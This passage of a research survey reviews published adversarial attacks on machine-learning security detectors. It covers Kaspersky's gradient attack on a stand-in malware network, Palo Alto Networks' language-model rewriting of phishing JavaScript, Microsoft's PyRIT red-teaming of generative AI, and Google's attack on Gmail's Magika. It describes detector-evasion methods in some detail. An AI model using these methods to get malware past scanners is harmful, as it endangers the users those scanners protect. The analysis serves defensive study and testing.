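After the 2020 contest, Balazs uploaded ten of the original files to VirusTotal, where an average of 79% of engines detected them. An average of 62% detected SECRET's altered versions. Crude methods also lowered detection, to 65% when he added sections of meaningless data and to 53% when he put the malware in an ordinary self-extracting archive.

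So an everyday compression program lowered detection more than the contest's winning method did. Ten files are too few for a precise comparison, and VirusTotal doesn't run full products. But the result is consistent with Endgame's tests, in which random changes did about as well as a trained agent. SECRET repeated the exercise with its 2021 files, and average detection fell from 73% to 49%.

Many detectors also treat packing itself as suspicious. When Balazs packed the Windows calculator with common packers in 2019, machine-learning engines on VirusTotal flagged the harmless program. A vendor can't block every packed file, because legitimate software companies also pack their programs.

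### From detectors to generative AI

The AI Red Team's published work has since moved to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The team began attacking such systems in 2022 with one-off scripts, as it had done with older models. The scripts became PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which Microsoft released in 2024.

PyRIT sends a prompt to an AI system, scores the response and uses the score to write the next prompt. Counterfit uses a similar loop to try to change a model's verdict, while PyRIT looks for harmful or insecure responses, which often have no single correct label. The same prompt can also produce different responses, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that the prompt won't work. In a test of one of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, the red team used PyRIT to generate and assess several thousand malicious prompts in hours instead of weeks.

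In 2025, the team published lessons from its work on 100 generative AI products. The team still considers model evasion, along with newer attacks such as prompt injection, but it also looks at safety failures, including those that ordinary users run into by accident. With this broader scope, the team is less likely to publish detailed tests of malware detectors.

It is unclear whether Microsoft still maintains Counterfit. When the company announced PyRIT in 2024, it said that Counterfit "still delivers value" for traditional machine-learning systems but didn't meet its needs for generative AI. It did not commit to updating Counterfit further. A vendor that wants to use Counterfit on a malware detector should first check that it still works with current versions of its attack libraries.

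## Kaspersky's attack on a copy of its malware network

Kaspersky published an attack on a malware detector of its own before its staff entered the 2021 contest. Its researchers thought earlier studies had not shown how well the machine-learning part of a leading product would withstand an attack. Several of those studies had attacked public models. One tried commercial engines but reported only an average across VirusTotal, where signatures and other methods also affect the verdicts.

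### The target was a stand-in

The results in Kaspersky's June 2021 article come from attacks on a network the researchers built themselves, which they call "a simple but well-functioning neural network similar to our product model". In the introduction, however, they say they set out to attack "our product anti-malware neural network models". They don't say how their network differed from the model in the product.

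Kaspersky's team tested its adversarial samples on a network it had built, but MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) names the target as "Kaspersky's Antimalware ML Model", and AVID's *Confusing Antimalware Neural Networks* (2023) repeats that description. MITRE also lists a step in which the researchers tested the altered malware against Kaspersky's product. Kaspersky's article mentions no such step, and it is the more reliable account because it is the only source MITRE cites. The confusion may have arisen because the team used the product to label files for one part of the study.

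### How the network reads a file

The network judges PE files without running them. Kaspersky gave it four groups of features:

- facts from the file's header, such as its size and the number of functions it imports
- the number and sizes of its sections
- statistics on the bytes in those sections, including how random they look and how often each value occurs
- the readable strings in the file

Strings are awkward because one file may contain ten and another ten thousand, while the network needs an input of fixed length. The team packed them into a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. A fixed set of hash functions converts each string into positions in the row, and the software sets the bits at those positions to 1. Here is a made-up filter with 12 bits and two hash functions:

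| String in the file | Bits set to 1 |
|---|---|
| A menu label | 3 and 8 |
| The name of a Windows function | 5 and 8 |
| An error message | 1 and 11 |

The network receives the row 101010010010. Two of the strings share bit 8, so its value doesn't identify which of them set it. Adding a string can turn a 0 into a 1 but never the reverse. Deleting the menu label would clear bit 3, but the function name would keep bit 8 on.

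The team trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. That is roughly 3,000 times as many as Endgame used for its stand-in, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the weaknesses the attack exposed. The network detected about 60% of the test malware at a rate of one false positive per 100,000 harmless files.

### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker can calculate how a small change in each feature would affect the network's score. The list of these effects is the gradient. If *F*(*x*) is the maliciousness score for a list of features *x*, the attacker can lower it by moving a small step against the gradient:

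*x* → *x* − *ε*∇*F*(*x*),

where *ε* sets the size of the step.

Applied freely, this formula soon produces numbers that no file could have. It might call for 412.6 bytes of one value and −3 of another. It might also call for removing a string that the malware needs. Kaspersky therefore let the attack add new sections and strings but not touch the existing sections, and set three limits:

- Sizes had to stay between zero and a modest maximum.
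- The byte statistics had to be consistent. In a new section of 1,000 bytes, for example, the counts of all the byte values had to add up to 1,000.
- Bits in the Bloom filter could change from 0 to 1 but not back.

The attack ran in a loop. Each time, it calculated the gradient, moved the section features one step, and turned on the one string bit expected to lower the score most. It then corrected any values that broke the limits.

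Kaspersky adapted the loop from an earlier attack but moved the correction inside it. This presumably helps because a single correction at the end could undo much of the progress. With a correction at every step, each new gradient is computed from values closer to those of a possible file.

### Two separate ways past the network

The full attack worked on about 89% of the malware that the network had originally detected. Kaspersky then limited the attack to one type of feature at a time. It still worked on 80% of the files when it changed only string bits. Changing only section statistics worked on 73%, with the best result at seven added sections.

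The table applies these rates to 1,000 malware files. Before any change, the network detects about 600 of them and misses the other 400. The last two rows come from a search for reusable sections.

| What the attack changes | Evasion rate | Files still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 600 |
| Strings and section statistics | 89% | 66 |
| Strings only | 80% | 120 |
| Section statistics only | 73% | 162 |
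| One averaged section for all files | 17% | 498 |
| A few averaged sections | 25–30% | 420–450 |

If the full attack works on every file that either limited attack can handle, then at least 80 + 73 − 89 = 64% of the detected files can evade the network with either limited attack alone. A vendor that dropped strings from the model would therefore leave most of the problem in place. It would also lose some ordinary detection, since strings are useful evidence.

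The attack chose some of the same string bits for many different files. The team traced these bits back to likely strings and found, for instance, the name of the Windows function that displays a message box, which is common in harmless programs. The team also ran the attack in reverse, to make harmless files look malicious, and found names of functions for downloading a file or reading another program's memory.

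Kaspersky calls both lists "consistent and plausible", and most of the strings make sense. But at least two strings, including fFMargins, appear in both. Because strings can share a bit, the team may have traced some bits to the wrong string. The same string can also make one file look innocent to a neural network and another look suspicious, depending on the other features. The lists are useful for checking what the network had learned, but a vendor couldn't repair the model just by deleting the strings on them.

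The reverse attack, which makes clean files look malicious, is also a threat. *AI under Attack*, a 2019 Kaspersky whitepaper by Chistyakov and Andreev, describes attackers planting malware features in clean files and sending them to services such as VirusTotal. If one engine wrongly flags one of these files, other vendors may copy the mistake and start blocking similar harmless files. Kaspersky's 2021 article gives no success rate for the reverse attack.

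### No single section worked for most files

The attack calculated a separate set of changes for each file. An attacker would save a lot of work with a universal section, one fixed block of data that makes almost any malware look harmless. People with no knowledge of machine learning could reuse the same block.

Kaspersky looked for a universal section by averaging the statistics of all the sections its attack had designed. Adding this average section let only 17% of the detected files evade the network. The team then grouped sections with similar statistics and averaged each group, which raised the rate to between 25% and 30%. It concluded that no universal section existed for the current version of the network.

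The method doesn't support such a strong conclusion. An average of successful sections may not be successful. If one section works because it is mostly text and another because it is mostly zeros, their average is neither. Searching for one section that works on many files at once might have done better, and 17% is already a fair result for such a crude attempt.

The team also doesn't report trying a fixed set of strings, although strings were the more effective half of the attack and many files shared the same useful bits. Chistyakov and Andreev describe an attack on Cylance in which strings from a single online game hid malware from the product. Cylance's product had a special allowance for that game, so the same method might not work on Kaspersky's network, but it was an obvious thing to test.

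### Hiding the model in the cloud helped little

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has the network. Kaspersky also ran a gray-box test, in which the network was on the company's servers and only the feature code was on the customer's machine.

The team trained surrogate models in four steps:

1. It collected a large number of malicious and harmless files that the original network had not trained on.
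2. It extracted their features. An outsider would have to reverse-engineer the product to do this.
3. It labeled the files in two ways, once with a full scan by the product and once with the original network's verdicts alone.
4. It trained several networks on the results, varying the number and size of their layers.

The team then attacked the surrogates with the same gradient method and tested the resulting samples on the original network. These samples worked about as well as the white-box samples, although the attack needed more steps. The extra steps make sense if the boundary between malicious and harmless differs slightly between a surrogate and the original, because a sample that barely evades the surrogate may not evade the original.

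In one comparison the gray-box attack did better than the white-box attack. Kaspersky found this surprising and didn't explain it. The original network's score may have barely changed in some regions, giving the white-box attack little information about which changes to make, while the surrogate's score gave clearer guidance. Whatever the reason, an attack with less information should not beat one with more if both use their information fully, so the 89% is probably not the most a white-box attacker could achieve.

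The test weakens some of Kaspersky's earlier advice. In 2019, Chistyakov and Andreev recommended cloud models because an intruder can't experiment on them in private. They accepted that someone could still send the cloud one altered file after another, but expected this to be slow and easy to notice. An attacker with a surrogate can test the altered files on their own computer. The vendor sees scans of ordinary files, and later some finished malware, but not the long series of near-identical files that would reveal the experiments.

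The cloud still offers some protection, because labeling a large collection takes many scans, which a vendor might notice. Kaspersky doesn't say how many scans its surrogates needed. Only the labels from full scans match what an outsider could get, because a customer normally sees the product's overall verdict. But these labels reflect the network's own verdicts less accurately, since the network flags only about 60% of the malware that the full product does. Kaspersky doesn't separate the two kinds of label when it discusses the results.

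The shared feature code, which gave the surrogates and the target exactly the same features, probably mattered most. In the contest later that year, Kaspersky's team had to guess how its targets measured files, and five of the six models still detected its first altered samples. This difference makes it harder to accept Kaspersky's presumption that other companies' detectors are vulnerable to the same attack. They may well be, but an attacker would first need to recover each company's feature code.

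### The attack changed lists of numbers

Kaspersky measured its evasion rates on altered feature lists. The article doesn't report that the team built files to match those lists and ran them to check that the malware still worked. The researchers say only that adding sections doesn't affect a program's execution "in most cases". That is reasonable, but the number of failures is unknown.

Kaspersky also simplified the string attack. A real string sets several bits in the Bloom filter, one for each hash function (or fewer if some coincide), but the attack set only the most useful one. The other bits might raise the score. Kaspersky says including them makes almost no difference in practice, but gives no figures.

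Adding strings to a file also changes its size and byte statistics, which are also inputs to the network. The attack on strings alone left those features unchanged, so the 80% figure applies to a change that nobody could make exactly. An attacker could probably compensate by adjusting the new sections as well, as the full attack did.

The contest entry is somewhat reassuring because the team did build real files with this technique for it. But the entry's own test models used EMBER's features rather than Kaspersky's, so their results don't confirm the 89%.

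### Distillation and random noise failed

Kaspersky also tried several published defenses on the network, starting with distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the original network's scores. A score such as 0.7 carries more information than the label "malware". Kaspersky's distilled network was still easy to fool, although in some earlier work distillation had made networks harder to attack by following gradients.

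The second defense was to add noise during training. The team added a random number of made-up sections, with typical sizes and statistics, to each file and gave every string bit a 5% chance of being switched on. They hoped the network would learn to ignore such additions, but this wasn't effective either.

Training on random noise prepares a network poorly for a deliberately chosen attack, as a rough calculation shows. If ten particular bits together make a malware file look harmless, and each has an independent 5% chance of being switched on, all ten will be on about once in ten trillion tries (0.05¹⁰). The network would almost certainly never see that combination in training, but an attacker can use the gradient to move toward it.

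Kaspersky's result is another reason to be cautious about CrowdStrike's twin files, which relied on random text in both training and testing. CrowdStrike's extra penalty might have worked better against carefully chosen additions, but neither company reports testing that.

The article doesn't mention adversarial training among the defenses the team tried, although they already had the altered feature lists and could have retrained the network on them. *How to keep a business safe from attacks through AI’s machine-learning*, a later Kaspersky article about the same team's work, recommends adding adversarial samples to the training data but gives no results.

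### A test that caught half the altered samples

The third defense was meant to detect altered files rather than strengthen the network. It used dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of the values inside a network to zero. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but Kaspersky left it on and scored each file several times, so a file's scores varied between runs.

The scores of adversarial samples varied much more. An ordinary file might score 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04, while an altered one might score 0.04, 0.41 and 0.15. The altered file's low score depends on a combination of features, and removing some of them can raise the score again. The team could flag any file whose scores had a standard deviation above a set limit. At one setting, this caught 50% of the adversarial samples and also flagged about 10% of the original ones.

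Of the 1,000 malware files in the earlier example, 534 evade the network after alteration. The test would recover about 267 of them, raising the number of detected files from 66 to about 333, which is still only a little over half of the original 600.

The false alarms are the bigger obstacle. The team compared altered malware with the same malware before alteration, so the 10% false-alarm rate applies to malicious files, and flagging those does customers no harm. In a product, the test would have to examine files that the network considers harmless, and the network would nearly always be right. Kaspersky gives no rate for harmless files. If they also set off the test 10% of the time, a million of them would produce 100,000 false alarms, compared with ten at the network's normal threshold.

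A stricter limit would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer adversarial samples. An attacker who knew about the test could look for changes that lower both the score and its variation. The article describes no such attack, so even the 50% figure applies only to an attacker unaware of the defense.

### Monotonic networks, recommended but not tested

The last defense was a monotonic network, whose score can't fall when someone adds content. Kaspersky argues that such a network would make its attack infeasible, which follows mathematically if adding content never lowers a feature's value. But it reports no experiment with a monotonic version of this network, so there are no figures for evasion or lost detection.

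A ban on negative weights suits the string features well, because adding a string can only switch bits on. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) studies networks with yes-or-no features of this kind. It starts with a strict ban, then relaxes it to recover some accuracy. Relaxing the ban weakens the guarantee, so a vendor that does this would need to attack the network again.

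Section statistics are harder to handle. Adding a block of zeros to a file can lower a feature such as the average randomness of its bytes, and a network with no negative weights would then give the file a lower score. The designers would have to replace or drop every feature that added content can lower.

Kaspersky's staff had already run into this problem in *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, where they built a monotonic network that reads logs of a program's behavior. The original network summarized parts of a log by their minimum, maximum and average values. A new entry can lower a minimum or an average, so the monotonic version kept only the maximum.

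The researchers trained the models on 2.9 million logs from Kaspersky's sandbox and tested them on another 1.2 million. On complete logs, the ordinary network had a ROC AUC of 0.999998, and the three monotonic versions scored between 0.987 and 0.994. The ordinary network scored a malicious log below a harmless one in about two of every million pairs, compared with roughly 6,000 to 13,000 for the monotonic versions.

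The monotonic versions did much better at classifying a program while it was still running. In a test on 1,000 logs, the ordinary network often changed its verdict partway through and its AUC fell to 0.511, hardly better than guessing, while the monotonic versions' AUC didn't fall. A static detector wouldn't gain in the same way, because it has the whole file from the start. Making it monotonic would probably cause much of the same loss in accuracy and improve only its resistance to added content.

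*Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2019), which Kaspersky discusses, describes an attack that alters the instructions inside a program instead of adding new material. A monotonic network would therefore offer no guarantee against it.

### What the other layers might catch

Kaspersky mainly responds to its own results by arguing that fooling one model doesn't get malware past the product. The product also watches what programs do, uses statistics from the cloud, and combines detection rules with several different models. Human analysts examine the difficult cases. Lucas and colleagues likewise advise adding methods that don't rely on machine learning.

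The labeling for the gray-box test gives some idea of how much the rest of the product contributes. The network flagged only about 60% of the malware that a full scan found, so other methods caught the remaining 40%. But this is weak evidence of how well the product would catch altered files, because the attack removes the network's detections, and the other methods might miss some of the malware that the network had caught.

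The team could have measured this by building the altered files, scanning them with the full product and counting how many it missed. MITRE's account includes a test against the product but no detection rate.

MITRE does record a case from another company that supports the argument. In December 2022, researchers found phishing pages with altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial detector. The pages evaded the model for detecting imitations of well-known brands, but other parts of the system flagged them. This is evidence from real attackers, but pages that evaded every part of the system would have been harder to find in the logs.

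Kaspersky also keeps some models out of attackers' hands by running them only in its lab, according to Chistyakov and Andreev. These models find features common to a group of malicious files. The product on the customer's machine receives a short fingerprint of the group and compares files with it. An attacker who takes the product apart can learn to avoid one fingerprint, but the model can produce another for the modified malware. Kaspersky must first obtain a copy of that malware, so the method may not protect the earliest victims.

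### No sign of a change to the product

Kaspersky doesn't appear to have announced any change to its static malware models as a result of the study. The monotonic approach for its behavioral system can't be a response to the attack, because Kaspersky had developed it by 2018.

Kaspersky's later statements mostly concern policy. Kaspersky (2023) lists AI-specific security audits among its safeguards and still prefers cloud models to models on customers' machines. That preference is defensible, since a vendor can replace a cloud model quickly and an attacker has to build a surrogate model first. But in Kaspersky's test, hiding the weights did little to reduce evasion.

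As of August 2026, Kaspersky's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* presents robustness against attackers as a design requirement for all its models and calls for red-teaming, but gives no evasion rates. The page describes decision trees and fingerprints for checking files before they run, and mentions a neural network only for analyzing behavior. It is therefore unclear which current model most resembles the one in the study. A short 2025 overview of the company's AI products doesn't mention adversarial samples, though Kaspersky wrote it for customers and would have had little reason to include them.

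The company has been more open about its spam filter. Kaspersky says its staff developed a statistical test to flag suspicious training data after they showed that fake spam could make the filter quarantine a real company's mail. In the same article, Alexey Antonov, who leads the malware research, says that adversarial attacks are not yet happening on a large scale because they take skilled data scientists and a lot of effort. That may be one reason a repair to the malware network seemed less urgent.

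## Palo Alto Networks' tests on traffic, domain-name and JavaScript detectors

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and web filters, have published attacks on detectors that examine data sent over a network. ATLAS records two from 2020, one on a detector of malware traffic and one on a detector of machine-generated domain names. In December 2024, the company published a longer study in which a language model rewrote malicious JavaScript until the company's own detector classified it as harmless.

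The original text on the two 2020 exercises, in *added palo alto case-studies* (keithmanville, 2020), is about a page long. The company doesn't appear to have published a fuller account.

### A copy of the command-traffic detector

Malware often receives its orders over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Each HTTP request starts with a header, a list of fields that describe the request. In the first exercise, Palo Alto Networks attacked a neural network that checks these headers for signs of malware.

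According to the description in MITRE's record, the researchers built the target model themselves. They based it on a public paper about URLNet, a neural network for recognizing malicious web addresses, and trained it on data similar to the production model's. They report that it performed about as well as the production model. The target was therefore a surrogate, though probably a better one than most outsiders could build. However, the July 2026 version of the ATLAS data still names the target as "Palo Alto Networks malware detection system", and AVID lists that system as affected.

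The team trained the detector on about 33 million harmless headers and 27 million malicious ones. It detected about 99% of malicious headers at a false positive rate of about 0.01%.

The researchers then removed header fields that malware doesn't usually need, such as those that control caching. They queried the model with each altered header and kept adjusting the header until the model misclassified it. The model had flagged known malware traffic with more than 99% confidence, but it classified the altered headers as harmless with more than 80% confidence.

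The malware would probably still work, because such fields are usually optional and the attacker also controls the server that receives the request, but the record includes no test of this. The record shows that evasion was possible. It doesn't include an evasion rate or show whether the altered headers fooled the production model.

Unlike most of the attacks on Windows malware detectors, this one removed content, so a monotonic model wouldn't necessarily have stopped it.

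In another article, Unit 42, the company's threat research team, reports that deep-learning models can identify modified and incomplete command traffic from malware such as Emotet. This is consistent with the exercise, because a model that handles accidental variation can still fail against changes an attacker has chosen by observing its outputs.

### Training on simulated command traffic

In November 2023, Unit 42 described a way to harden a related detector. Yu Fu, who was also credited in the 2020 update, was a co-author. The detector looks for traffic from Empire, a tool that penetration testers and criminals use to control computers they have broken into. Users can change how Empire's traffic looks by editing a settings file called a profile, so fixed signatures miss many variants.

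Unit 42 built a program that randomly changes the values in known profiles and runs the real Empire software with them to generate traffic. A second program keeps a new profile only if it causes different lines of Empire's code to run. Once the team has enough new profiles, it retrains the detector on the traffic from those profiles along with the original data, giving the simulated attacks extra weight.

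Because the traffic comes from working software, this method avoids much of the breakage that affects edited Windows files. But the changes are random, and the article doesn't describe using the detector's verdicts to choose them, so many of the samples may not have evaded the detector. The filter may also discard useful variants. For example, changing the browser name in the header changes the traffic, but the software may still run the same lines of code.

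Unit 42 says the retrained model is "guaranteed to have a good detection rate" on adversarial samples. Giving samples extra weight in training can't guarantee that for new attacks. The article gives no detection, evasion or false positive rates.

### One inserted string against a domain-name model

The second ATLAS exercise concerned domain generation algorithms, which malware uses to compute new addresses for its operator's server. MITRE again names a Palo Alto Networks product as the target, but its description of the exercise says the researchers acquired a publicly available model. The model, from a 2018 paper by Bin Yu and colleagues, was a convolutional neural network that detected telling patterns in short runs of characters. Its code was on GitHub.

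The researchers tested the detector on about 50 million domain names from 64 malware families. It detected more than 70% of the names in only 16 families, and they limited the attack to those. Inserting one string once into each name reduced the detection rate to below 25% for all 16 families.

The record gives no evasion rate, but detection of each family fell from above 70% to below 25%, so more than 64% of the names originally detected must have evaded the model after the change. For example, if the model had detected 70 of 100 names before the change and 25 after it, at least 45 of the original 70 would have evaded it, or 64%.

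Endgame had trained a neural network, DeepDGA, to invent evasive names, but here a single edit was enough to evade detection. Neither version of the record identifies the string or indicates whether it varied between names. If every name contained the same unusual string, a vendor could fix the problem by blocking names that contain it; otherwise, the vendor would probably have to retrain the model.

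According to the original text, the technique can evade "almost all" detectors of this kind; MITRE's current version has "most" instead. Both give results for only one model, which already performed poorly on three-quarters of the families. The researchers also recommend using the technique to test any such detector before release, which is sensible, but the record doesn't show whether the company's own product passed.

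Real attackers have used small spelling changes too. Unit 42 found 178 domains whose names seem to combine dictionary words with some letters missing. One example is "pictidentifyive", perhaps from "picture", "identify" and "five". Unit 42 believes the attackers dropped letters to evade traditional detection.

### Rewriting JavaScript with a language model

JavaScript is the language that makes web pages interactive, and phishing pages often use it to steal passwords. The same behavior can be written in many ways, so an attacker can rewrite a script without changing what it does. Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* describes an attack that uses a language model to do the rewriting.

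The researchers prepared a set of instructions, each for one kind of change, such as renaming variables or writing a function in a different way. The attack then repeats a loop:

1. The language model applies each remaining instruction separately to the current script.
2. A behavior-analysis tool checks the new versions, and the attack discards any that behave differently from the original.
3. The detector scores the rest.
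4. The attack keeps the version with the largest drop in score and removes the instruction that produced it from the set.

This is a greedy search, because it takes the best next step without planning ahead. With *n* instructions, it needs at most *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 new versions. Five instructions would require at most 15 versions, while trying them in every order would mean 120 sequences.

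The behavior check simulates several paths through the script and lists what the script could do on each, such as redirecting the visitor or inserting content into the page. This check is more thorough than those in most of the vendors' tests on Windows files. It is needed because language models make mistakes when rewriting scripts. *On Obfuscating JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models*, a student thesis, found that some rewritten scripts behaved differently, contained errors or had barely changed.

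The attack reversed the detector's verdict on 88% of a few hundred malicious scripts. Unit 42 says the attack can evade detectors such as the company's own IUPG and PhishingJS. It doesn't say which of the two was tested for the 88% figure, or whether customers were using the same version. Still, a test on the company's own detector is closer to a product test than either ATLAS exercise.

The attack needs the detector's exact score, which an outsider may not have. Unit 42 does not report the detector's threshold or false positive rate.

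### How three small edits added up

The study follows one phishing script through three edits. The first removed unnecessary whitespace. Unit 42 calls the resulting drop in score "very slight", which is accurate for the probability but misleading about the effect on the model.

A detector of this type usually adds up evidence and converts the sum into a probability *p* with the function σ. The sum is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The table shows log-odds calculated from the published scores, assuming that this detector works the same way.

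| Version of the script | Score | Log-odds | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99999976 | 15.2 | – |
| Whitespace removed | 0.998 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Text strings split | 0.91 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Variables renamed | 0.008 | −4.9 | 7.2 |

On this scale, removing whitespace had the largest effect of the three. It barely changed the score, but only because the score started so close to 1. A vendor that looks only for large drops in the score could therefore miss the most damaging step of an attack.

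None of these edits changes what the script does. Before the detector sees the script, software could undo much of their effect by standardizing spacing and variable names and rejoining split strings. This wouldn't reverse deeper changes, such as a rewritten function, but it would make the attacker work harder. Unit 42 doesn't report trying it.

### Other scanners and ordinary obfuscation tools

In this example, 13 vendors on VirusTotal flagged the original script, and none flagged the rewritten one, even four days later. Unit 42 takes this as evidence that the attack transfers to other detectors. It also says that detections fell significantly across its samples, but gives no average, so the size of the typical drop is unknown.

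The example also has no control. Some of the 13 vendors may have recognized only the exact original file, in which case almost any edit would have evaded them. Most engines on VirusTotal had missed even the original. A better test would compare the rewritten scripts with copies containing a few random edits, since random changes did about as well as a trained agent in Endgame's VirusTotal tests.

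Criminals already have tools that disguise JavaScript automatically. Unit 42 compared the language model with a popular one, obfuscator.io, by measuring the entropy of the text each produced. Entropy measures how unpredictable the characters are:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the text made up of character *i*. A text that repeats a single letter has an entropy of 0, and one that uses four letters equally often has an entropy of 2. The language model's scripts had entropies much closer to those of the originals, while the tool's were more random.

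This supports Unit 42's view that the model's code looks more natural, and ThreatDown's *Has AI changed malicious script obfuscation techniques* cites the finding as a reason such code seems less suspicious. But the comparison measured randomness rather than evasion. Unit 42 doesn't report how often the tool's scripts got past the same detector, so the language model's advantage over ordinary tools is unmeasured.

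### Retraining on rewritten phishing scripts

To strengthen the detector, the researchers collected real phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier and made 10,000 rewritten versions of them. They added these versions to the detector's training data, retrained it and tested it on real malicious scripts from 2022 and later. The detection rate rose by 10%.

The 10,000 in the title of The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024) matches the number of these training samples. The 88% evasion rate came from a separate experiment on a few hundred scripts.

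The retraining test is stronger than Endgame's because its test scripts came from real attackers and from a later period, so the retrained detector couldn't do well merely by recognizing marks left by the research team's rewriting system. The result suggests that the rewritten samples helped the detector handle changes in phishing scripts over time. Unit 42 similarly proposes that the retrained model may depend less on superficial details.

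Unit 42 doesn't say whether the 10% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, and it gives no false positive rate. It also doesn't compare the result with retraining on 10,000 scripts from an ordinary obfuscation tool, a comparison that would show whether a language model was needed.

Unit 42 doesn't report attacking the retrained detector, so there is no figure from after the retraining to compare with the 88%. The 10% gain isn't comparable because it was measured on ordinary malware rather than on scripts rewritten to fool this detector. Unit 42 could easily have run the same loop against the new model. A fuller test would also vary the instructions and the language model, since an attacker could change either.

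The study describes rewriting only malicious scripts, so the detector may have learned to treat the language model's style as a sign of malware. It could then flag harmless pages whose developers used a similar model. Altering harmless items too, as CrowdStrike did for its twin files, would reduce this risk.

Unit 42 says it retrained the detector on tens of thousands of rewritten samples and now runs it in Advanced URL Filtering, Palo Alto Networks' web-filtering service. It gives three examples of phishing scripts that the detector caught in November 2024, before they had appeared on VirusTotal. One closely resembled a script from May 2022 but sent stolen passwords through the messaging app Telegram. The examples show that the retrained detector worked on real pages, but they don't show that the old one would have missed these scripts.

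### Why defenses against added content may not help

Palo Alto Networks had already worked on resistance to added content. In an article on IUPG ("innocent until proven guilty"), Unit 42 describes attackers who hide malicious code in a large amount of harmless content. *INNOCENT UNTIL PROVEN GUILTY (IUPG)*, a 2021 patent application, calls IUPG models "adversary resistant".

Adding content to a file leaves the original malicious code in place, so a detector can succeed by finding that code and ignoring everything else. Rewriting the malicious code may remove the patterns that the detector learned to find.

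A monotonic model's score is guaranteed not to fall as long as no feature value falls. Suppose one feature records whether a script contains a variable called "stolenPassword" and another whether it contains one called "a". Renaming the variable from "stolenPassword" to "a" changes the two features from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Because the first value has fallen, the guarantee no longer applies and the score may fall too.

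A monotonic model could still help if its features described what a script does. Rewriting the script without changing its behavior would then leave those features unchanged, as long as the detector could observe all of that behavior. Analyzing running code is therefore a better defense against rewriting than just banning negative weights.

The 2024 attack's example targets included IUPG, which suggests that its resistance to additions was not enough. But Unit 42 gives no separate result for IUPG, so it may have resisted rewriting better than PhishingJS did. Unit 42's *PhishingJS* describes the PhishingJS model as trained on the code inside a page's script tags, which is the code the rewriting attack changes.

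### Phishing code generated in the visitor's browser

In 2024, Unit 42 argued that language models struggled to write malware from scratch but could easily rewrite it. In its next study, from January 2026, Unit 42 built a demonstration page that contains no malicious code when it loads. Once open, the page requests pieces of code from a public language-model service and assembles them into a phishing form in the visitor's browser.

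The service returns slightly different code on each visit, and the code comes from a domain that many companies trust. The researchers used this method to recreate a page from a real phishing campaign. Their final instructions produced working code in most attempts, but the researchers give no exact rate.

This attack avoids the company's repaired static detector, which examines the page before the malicious script exists. Training the detector on more rewritten scripts wouldn't help. A detector could look for the instructions to the language model in the page, but Unit 42 expects plain text to be harder to evaluate than conventionally disguised code.

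Unit 42 recommends watching what a page does in the browser and opening suspicious pages in an isolated browser to inspect the finished result. Such analysis is also needed for attacks that don't involve language models. The company says that 36% of the malicious pages it detects each day already assemble code while running.

In a 2026 interview, Unit 42 presented the study as evidence of a gap between how organizations detect phishing and how modern attacks work. The study is a demonstration and doesn't measure an evasion rate against the company's products. Palo Alto Networks says that its Advanced URL Filtering and Prisma Browser offer better protection against such attacks, but it gives no detection rate for either.

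## Google's attack on the file-type model inside Gmail's malware scanning

An email scanner has to know a file's type before it can look for the right kind of malware. Gmail identifies file types partly with Magika, a small neural network that Google built for this purpose. Fooling Magika may be enough to get malware delivered, even though Magika itself doesn't judge whether a file is malicious.

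*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the version of Magika that Gmail was using. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind, and several had helped build Magika. They got the Gmail team's permission before trying the attack on the live service, and published the study in October 2025, after Gmail had deployed a fix.

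### A router in front of the scanners

Thorough malware scanning takes too much time and computing power to run on every attachment, so Gmail scans in three stages. A quick check looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds nothing, a router identifies the file's type and sends the file to one or more specialized scanners. Each scanner looks for one kind of malware, such as malicious PDFs or malicious JavaScript.

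Gmail uses Magika alongside older type-checking tools, relying on it for the file types it recognizes better than they do. Google's *Magika* (2024), the post announcing the model's public release, credits it with sending 11% more files to specialized scanners for malicious documents. The model also helps Gmail enforce its ban on attached programs.

Suppose the PDF scanner catches 95% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners catch none. If the router sends a share *m* of these PDFs to the wrong scanner, the system's detection rate is

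*D* = (1 − *m*) × 0.95.

With perfect routing, *D* is 95%. If an attacker can misroute 90% of the files, *D* falls to 9.5%, even though the PDF scanner hasn't changed. Improving that scanner hardly helps, because even a perfect one would raise *D* only to 10%. The fix has to change either the router or the rule that a single router determines which scanners check a file.

### What Magika reads

Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, explain how the model works. It reads 512 bytes from the beginning of a file, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end, or 1,536 in total. If the file is too short, the software fills the gaps with a special value. The network then computes a number *z* for each of 113 file types and turns these numbers into probabilities:

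*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / (e^(*z*₁) + … + e^(*z*₁₁₃)).

Magika has a separate threshold for each file type and reports the most probable type that passes its threshold. If none passes, it gives a generic answer such as "unknown".

Fratantonio and colleagues trained the network on 24 million files and tested it on 1.2 million others, where its average F1 score was 99%. An F1 score is high only if the model finds most files of a type and is usually right when it names that type. The best older tool scored 88%, even when the comparison left out file types it didn't support. The older tools mostly use handwritten rules, which can be fragile. One popular tool recognized a line of JavaScript only after someone deleted the spaces around an equals sign.

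Reading a fixed number of bytes keeps Magika fast. It takes about six milliseconds per file when it processes many files on one processor core, and a huge file takes little longer than a small one. But in a three-megabyte file, it reads only about one byte in 2,000, so an attacker can leave the rest of the file unchanged.

### Choosing which bytes to change

The attacker wants Magika to give the true type a low probability. A convenient measure of progress is the loss,

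*L*(*x*) = −ln *p*(true type),

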